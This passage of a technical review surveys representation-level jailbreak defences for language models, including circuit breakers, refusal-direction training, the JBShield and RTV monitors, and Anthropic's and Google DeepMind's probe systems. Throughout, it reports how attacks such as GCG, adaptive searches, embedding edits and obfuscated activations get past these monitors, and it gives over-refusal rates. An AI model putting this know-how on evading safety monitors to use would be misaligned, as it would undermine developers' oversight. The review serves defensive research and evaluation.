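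Yi and colleagues designed a variant, LATPC, to reduce this cost. In training, it removes only the dimensions in which the difference between harmful and harmless requests is most consistent. When the trained model is in use, a linear classifier checks whether a state looks like one from a harmless request that merely sounds harmful. If so, the system moves the state just far enough to look ordinary. In Llama-3-8B, this calibration lowered over-refusal from 52.3% to 36.2%, which is still well above the original 10.0%. (The paper's main results give 26.2% for the same system.)

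The calibration also had an unintended effect on an existing attack based on random search, whose success rate against Llama fell from 67.9% to 13.8%. Moving states towards the harmless side should make a model more willing to answer, and the attack's success rate against Mistral did rise, from 10.7% to 26.4%. On a second set of harmful requests, the attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time against the calibrated Llama model, so the 13.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's robustness.

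### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, took a different approach. Instead of teaching the model to refuse under a disturbance, their training changes the internal states that harmful text produces. With $h_{\text{old}}$ for a state in the original model and $h_{\text{new}}$ for the same state in the trained one, the loss is

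$$L = c_s \max\big(0,\, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) + c_r \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

The first term applies to harmful text and the second to text whose states should stay the same. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls and $c_r$ rises. If the original state on a harmful reply is $(4, 2)$, a new state of $(-1, 2)$ is at right angles to it, so the first term is zero.

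This training disrupts the internal states beyond the refusal boundary rather than targeting the boundary itself, so a jailbroken model may start to answer and then produce nonsense. The average success rate over a range of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B, with almost no change in general ability. Llama refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests after the training, up from 2.2%.

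Zou and colleagues also compared states with and without the training. When they supplied the opening of a harmful reply, the states diverged sharply from layer 10 onward, before the model had written anything itself. This confirms, but only for a few example prompts, that the training had its intended effect inside the model.

The defence has done less well in later tests. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% success rate against both published models by editing the input embeddings directly, which users of a chat service cannot do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defence gave little protection against multi-turn attacks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that CodeAttack succeeded 45.7% of the time against the protected Llama-3-8B.

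That paper also shows that measuring geometry only after training can be misleading. Removing the refusal direction computed from the protected Llama model gave a success rate of 1.2%, while removing the direction computed from the original model gave 48.0%. A researcher who used only the new direction would have concluded that refusal no longer depended on any such direction. The old direction may still matter but be harder to find after training.

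### Boundary, margin or spread

Disturbing a model's internal states during training could move the refusal boundary, widen the margin around it, spread refusal over more directions, or only protect against the particular disturbance used. There is some evidence on each possibility except the wider margin.

Yi and colleagues plotted the model's internal states before and after training. Harmless requests that sound harmful moved from among the ordinary harmless ones to between the harmless and harmful groups. Jailbreak prompts, which had overlapped with harmless requests, became easier to tell apart from them. If the plots are reliable, the training moved both kinds of prompt towards the refusing side, which would explain why robustness and over-refusal rose together.

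Nobody seems to have measured how far plain harmful requests lie from the refusal boundary before and after such training. Comparing raw distances would not be enough, because training can also lengthen the states. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues deal with a similar problem by dividing the difference of means by the average length of the states in the same layer. The same correction would make distances from the boundary easier to compare across models.

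The best evidence that training can spread refusal across multiple directions comes from Coalson and Hong. They find a direction whose removal ends refusal, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find another direction, remove both, and train again, continuing for ten rounds. In the finished Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, where each round removed only the newest direction, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%.

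This shows that refusal survives without the ten directions, but it doesn't show that all ten normally support it. The last five were almost inactive on harmful prompts, so the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in a way that no single direction captures. Jailbreaks weakened the first five by 10% to 58%, and none suppressed all of them. The jailbreaks therefore still moved the states as the boundary-crossing account predicts, but no longer far enough to end refusal.

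Varying the wording of refusals in training data may be a simpler way to spread refusal across more internal directions. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) linked the fragility of refusals in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to their repetitive openings in its training data. Similar openings produce similar training updates, which concentrate refusal in a few directions. More varied openings could make refusal harder to remove, though the evidence comes from a single model.

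The last possibility is that training protects only against the disturbance it uses. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tests this directly with its own method, DeepRefusal, which removes one fixed refusal direction at random layers and tokens while the model learns to refuse, even after a harmful reply has begun. The method selects each layer and each token with probability $p$, so at $p = 0.5$ it disturbs about a quarter of the states. The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B.

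| $p$ | Removing the direction | CodeAttack | GCG | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 14.0% | 34.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 0.8% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At $p = 0.3$, removing the direction still worked 73.5% of the time, but the model had become almost immune to CodeAttack, which the training never used. The training therefore did more than block the disturbance it used. Over-refusal rose with $p$, as the two-number example suggests. The benefit did not carry over to every model, since CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B at the recommended setting.

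The choice of direction also mattered. When the researchers recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, removing the original direction from the trained model still led to harmful answers 69.3% of the time. They found the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

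### Keeping refusal through later training

Developers often train a finished model further for a particular task, which can weaken its refusals. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) tracked the refusal cone of Llama-3.1-8B while they fine-tuned the model on just ten harmful examples. The model's internal states on harmful requests moved away from the original cone, and the cone rotated. Afterward, the model answered 69% to 75% of the harmful requests in each of three test sets.

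Their defence freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its internal states. A penalty discourages edits inside the refusal cone's directions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \lVert P(\tilde h - h) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the state before the edit, $\tilde h$ is the state after it, and $P$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. If the only such direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, an edit of $(3, 4)$ has a penalty of 25, while an equally long edit of $(4, -3)$ has a penalty of 0.

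With this penalty, at most 2.0% of attacks on Llama and 3.0% on Gemma 2 9B succeeded after the same ten examples. However, another column in the results appears to give the share of replies with the highest harmfulness score, which is 21% to 33% for Llama. That is hard to reconcile with so few successful attacks. Accuracy on mathematics, instruction-following and reasoning tests was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

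The penalty protects refusals only if the person training the model uses it, so anyone who has the weights and wants to remove refusal can train without it. The main tests used harmful requests without jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the preserved geometry resists an attack.

### Tests with adaptive attacks

Coalson and Hong reran the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR searches against every defended model. Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6% for their own method, 2.1% for latent adversarial training and 3.3% for DeepRefusal. The difference between the first two could be chance, but their own models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training. These results are independent evidence for the two older methods, although the searches were general and not designed around each defence.

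Other independent results are worse. In tests by Yi and colleagues, ReFAT reduced the success rate of a random-search attack only from 91.8% to 88.1% on Llama-3-8B, although it reduced it from 24.5% to 3.8% on Gemma 7B. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests a set of defences, including circuit breakers, with stronger adaptive attacks and finds overall that such attacks get past existing defences. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) likewise warns that tests without adaptive attacks overestimate robustness.

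The most encouraging result against adaptive attacks comes from the developers of a defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) studies training that aims to keep a model's internal states the same whether or not a jailbreak surrounds the request. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. In tests with 100 requests, the attacker's success rate fell from 94% to 1% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 100% to 0% on Qwen3-8B. But this kind of attacker learns from its successes, so it may learn very little when almost every attempt fails. Starting the attacker with jailbreaks known to work on the defended model would make the test harder.

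## Watching and limiting internal states while the model runs

A developer can also act on a model's internal states while it runs, without changing its weights. A monitor, such as SALO or TrajGuard, reads the states and raises an alarm when they look wrong. The system can then refuse, stop the reply or run a slower check. A limiter, such as activation capping or Activation Boundary Defense, pushes the states back towards a normal range and lets the model continue.

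A monitor's false alarm means a harmless user waits longer or gets a refusal, while a limiter that acts by mistake changes the reply itself. Some limiters act only after a monitor has raised an alarm, so they can't stop an attack that the monitor misses.

### JBShield's two tests

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) combine a monitor with a limiter. They argue that a model usually recognises the harm in a jailbreak prompt but also represents something that favours compliance. They call the first the toxic concept and the second the jailbreak concept, and their monitor flags a prompt only if it detects both.

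Each concept is a direction. For the toxic concept, the researchers pair 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones at random, subtract the harmless state from the harmful one in each pair, and take the main direction of the differences, $v_t$. The jailbreak direction $v_j$ comes from jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones in the same way. For a new prompt with state $x$, the monitor computes

$$s_t = \cos(x - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\; v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(x - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\; v_j)$$

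where each $\mu$ is a group's average state. In practice, the two scores come from separately chosen layers. Suppose $v_t = (1, 0)$, $v_j = (0, 1)$, the harmless average is $(0, 0)$, the harmful average is $(4, 0)$ and both thresholds are 0.5.

| Prompt | State | $s_t$ | $s_j$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.97 | Alarm |
| Plain harmful request | (5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | No alarm |
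| Harmless role play | (1, 4) | 0.24 | 0.80 | No alarm |

The monitor leaves plain harmful requests for the model to refuse on its own. After an alarm, the limiter adds a multiple of $v_t$ to the state and subtracts a multiple of $v_j$. The size of each change is the difference between the two groups' average projections, so it is based on how real prompts differ.

Across nine attacks on five open models, the monitor was 95% accurate on average, and Zhang and colleagues report that the limiter cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. The limiter did worst on Mistral 7B, where GCG still succeeded 36% of the time. Without the toxic push, the average success rate was 12%, and without the jailbreak push it was 13%, so either push alone produces most of the reduction. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding a similar direction, so the limiter could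 restore refusal whatever the jailbreak had done. Its success therefore doesn't show that jailbreaks work by removing the harm signal.

The toxic concept also responds to things other than harm. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless content, the monitor still flagged about 81% of them on Mistral 7B and Vicuna-13B, compared with 3% to 9% on the other three models. On Mistral and Vicuna, it was evidently reacting to the role play in the prompts. JBShield also needs sample jailbreaks for each kind of attack.

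Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks and reported a success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. In the main tests of *Revisiting JBShield*, a different adaptive attack on the same model succeeded up to 53.4% of the time.

### Distance from both ordinary groups

JBShield looks for a resemblance to known jailbreaks. In May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* introduced a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which looks for prompts that don't resemble ordinary ones. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which TrajGuard also uses. For a list of readings $f$ and a group with average $\mu$, the distance is

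$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each reading varies within the group and how the readings vary together. Suppose we take one reading from each of two layers, and both readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second point is more unusual because the two readings normally rise and fall together.

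A classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts has no label for a state that resembles neither. Suppose a single reading averages 0.2 on harmless prompts and −0.2 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The classifier gives both labels a probability of one half for a reading of 0, as it would for a prompt that is hard to classify. The reading's Mahalanobis distance from each group's mean is 4, which marks the state as abnormal. RTV raises an alarm if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold.

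### Fifteen readings from one model

RTV measures the cosine similarity between Llama-3-8B's internal state and the refusal direction in layers 18, 25 and 32, at each of the last five tokens. The researchers calibrated these 15 measurements on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, without any jailbreak examples, and set the threshold to flag 5% of those prompts.

They then tested RTV on 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. The median distance was 7.1 for these prompts and 2.7 for both kinds of ordinary prompt, harmless and plain harmful. Ordinary prompts score well above zero because small deviations on 15 readings add up. The AUROC, here the probability that a random attack prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, was 0.99. RTV caught all 164 attack prompts at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and 133 at a rate of 1%.

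Reading layer 18 alone, at the same five positions, was enough to detect 97.6% of the attack prompts, so most of this detection did not require following the state through the layers.

The researchers also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The better of their two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute the low rate to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless. That explanation is hard to accept, because a state that moves away from refusal should look more harmless if the boundary-crossing account is right. The paper's plots also show harmless prompts as positive on the refusal direction and harmful ones as negative, the reverse of what the direction's definition implies. Reversing all the signs would not change the distances, but the mismatch makes the explanation harder to interpret.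 The attack may be difficult simply because the attacker has to control 15 readings at once.

These results cover one model and one family of attack, and RTV's designers ran the tests themselves. They chose the readings after examining how this attack changed the model's states, so the AUROC of 0.99 isn't fully independent of the attack, even though the calibration used no jailbreaks. On nine standard attacks, RTV detected every prompt from five and 96% of handwritten jailbreaks, but only 88% of GCG, 72% of AutoDAN and 58% of PAIR prompts. JBShield's accuracy on those last three was 98%, 97% and 77%, but it had been given examples of each.

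### States between harmful and harmless

In layer 18, the states from the attack on JBShield lay between the harmless and harmful groups, with readings near zero. By layer 32, they had moved towards the harmful group. This complicates the idea that a jailbreak is a single crossing from a refusing region into a complying one, because the model complied from states that didn't look like those of requests it normally answers, and a prompt's apparent position depended on the layer.

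There could still be a refusal boundary. If harmful requests measured −0.2, the attack 0 and harmless requests 0.2, a boundary at −0.1 would put the attack on the complying side. But a probe trained to separate ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones would have its boundary near 0, so it could not classify the attack reliably.

The middle region may also be specific to this attack, which the researchers designed to evade a particular detector. They report that PAIR prompts lie close to the harmless group instead. Dang and colleagues also found attack families in several places, so a monitor that checks only one location will probably miss some families.

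### Making monitors harder to evade

According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can evade leading monitors of internal states, including ones that use Mahalanobis distance. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) later found that, in very small models, a learned monitor resisted an attack designed to evade it, but stronger monitors still missed other attacks.

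In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both provided more practical evidence by publishing accounts of probes for their commercial models. Those models are older than the ones now in use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the guarded model's internal states at every layer and token while the model writes.

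Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the alarm has to come partway through. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

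where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau = 1$, averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening barely counts. In a harmless one, the probe's most confident false alarm counts most. The averaging also keeps one stray token from raising an alarm, since a score of 8 among fifteen scores of −1 averages only −0.44.

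The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The weighting and the averaging each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. Reading every layer worked better than reading fewer, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. The probe almost matched a separate classifier made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone. The probe and the classifier also ranked the attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that internal states carry information that a classifier reading only the text tends to miss.

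### Cost and red-teaming at Anthropic

In the final system, a high probe score sends the exchange to the separate classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of both scores. The researchers ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic.

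The table compares this system with three earlier designs that had no probe. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
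| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The probe takes little extra compute because it reads states the model has already computed. Reading 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

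The evidence for greater robustness is less certain than the saving. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Even at that rate, if discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Bounty participants also found no attack that made the third system answer all eight questions in comparable detail, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

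Anthropic's probe is trained on labels for whether an exchange contains harmful content, so it detects something close to harmfulness rather than distance from the refusal boundary. It could therefore still catch a role-play jailbreak that weakens the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact.

### Long prompts and Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these probes read only the model's activations on the user's input, at one middle layer.

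The main difficulty was the length of prompts. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted probes they could train on short prompts that would still work on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful request inside a large body of code. Using the highest score at any token avoids this, but a long harmless prompt has many tokens, and a high score on any one of them could cause a false alarm. The probe they selected for further tests takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

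The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
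| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| "Adaptive" red-teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did about as well as the language model on short attacks and better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It was clearly worse on multi-turn attacks and on the red-teaming prompts. Although the red-teaming prompts are called "adaptive", another model rewrote each request only once, with no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could try repeatedly would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

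Even a 0.7% false-alarm rate is too high if the probe alone triggers refusals. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the probe catches 91% of attacks. In a million prompts, it would catch 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and otherwise sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini and had a lower overall error than the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

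### The defence trilemma

None of these systems catches every attack. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, published in April, prove that one kind of defence never can. They consider a wrapper $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Let $f(x)$ measure the harmfulness of the model's behaviour on prompt $x$, and count the behaviour as safe if $f(x) < \tau$. The theorem assumes that $f$ is continuous, that it is below $\tau$ for some prompts and above $\tau$ for others, and that distinct prompts have separate neighbourhoods. It also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't divide into separate pieces. Then $D$ can't have all three of these properties:

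- **Continuity.** Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation.** Safe prompts stay unchanged, so $D(x) = x$ whenever $f(x) < \tau$.
- **Completeness.** Every rewritten prompt is safe, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for all $x$.

To see why, suppose that $D$ is continuous and leaves all safe prompts unchanged. The safe region can't include its whole edge, or it would be disconnected from the rest of the space. So there is a prompt $z$ outside the region with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. These safe prompts score below $\tau$, so $z$ scores exactly $\tau$ because the score is continuous. $D$ leaves them unchanged, so it must also leave $z$ unchanged because $D$ is continuous. Then $D(z)$ still scores $\tau$, which isn't safe, so $D$ is not complete.

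For example, let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. A utility-preserving wrapper leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so if it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. A wrapper that sends every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 would make every prompt safe, but it is not continuous at 0.5.

This version of the theorem guarantees only that a borderline prompt gets through. A stronger version covers clearly unsafe prompts but needs further assumptions. Let $K$ limit how much $D$ can stretch the distance between two prompts, and let $\ell$ limit how fast harmfulness changes along the wrapper's rewrites. Then $x$ stays unsafe whenever

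$$f(x) > \tau + \ell\,(K+1)\,\mathrm{dist}(x, z)$$

This is because $D$ leaves $z$ in place, so it can't move a nearby prompt very far. If harmfulness rises steeply enough away from $z$, the wrapper can't move the prompt far enough to offset the increase.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorting prompts into a grid by how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. With one smooth wrapper, the condition applied to three of the 82 filled cells, and all three stayed unsafe. That wrapper moved prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal harmfulness, so it was not a serious defence. Another wrapper, which could make prompts jump up to eight cells, made every cell safe. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only continuous wrappers.

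### Does the theorem apply to text?

The proof is correct and computer-checked, but its assumptions don't fit text well. Prompts are separate strings with nothing between them, so in the usual mathematical treatment they don't form a connected space. Every wrapper then counts as continuous, and the argument about nearby prompts fails because no prompt is the limit of others. The paper gives a two-prompt example in which a wrapper has all three properties.

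One of Bhatt and colleagues' two responses is to show that a continuous function on a connected space can fit any finite set of harmfulness scores that has some below $\tau$ and some above. The theorem applies to that function, but the borderline point it guarantees may not correspond to any real prompt. Steered states that no prompt can reach pose the same difficulty.

They also prove a version for finite sets, where a wrapper that preserves utility and makes everything safe must map two different prompts to the same output. If $u$ is unsafe and $D(u)$ is safe, then $D$ leaves $D(u)$ unchanged, so it maps both $u$ and $D(u)$ to $D(u)$. Mapping different prompts to the same output doesn't prevent a wrapper from being safe. A wrapper that replaced every harmful request with a request for a polite refusal would also map different prompts to the same output.

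The theorem doesn't cover defences that can reject a prompt, as the paper states, because they don't have to turn every prompt into another prompt. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's monitors can reject prompts. They also use thresholds, so a tiny change in score can change the outcome completely. They miss attacks and raise false alarms because their detection is imperfect, and the theorem doesn't rule out reducing these errors with better detection.

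The argument fits limiters better because vectors of real numbers do form a connected space, although Bhatt and colleagues don't apply it to limiters. Suppose a model behaves safely when its state's projection onto some axis is above 3. A continuous limiter that leaves all safe states unchanged must also leave a state at exactly 3 unchanged, and that state isn't safe. It can still make every state below 3 safe, for example by moving a projection of 2 to 4 and one of 2.9 to 3.1. To make the borderline state safe as well, it has to change some safe states. Moving every state below 3.2 up to 3.2 makes all the results safe, but it also changes the safe states between 3 and 3.2. In this simple case, complete protection requires only small changes to a narrow band of safe states. It is harder to find an axis that separates safe and unsafe behaviour so cleanly.
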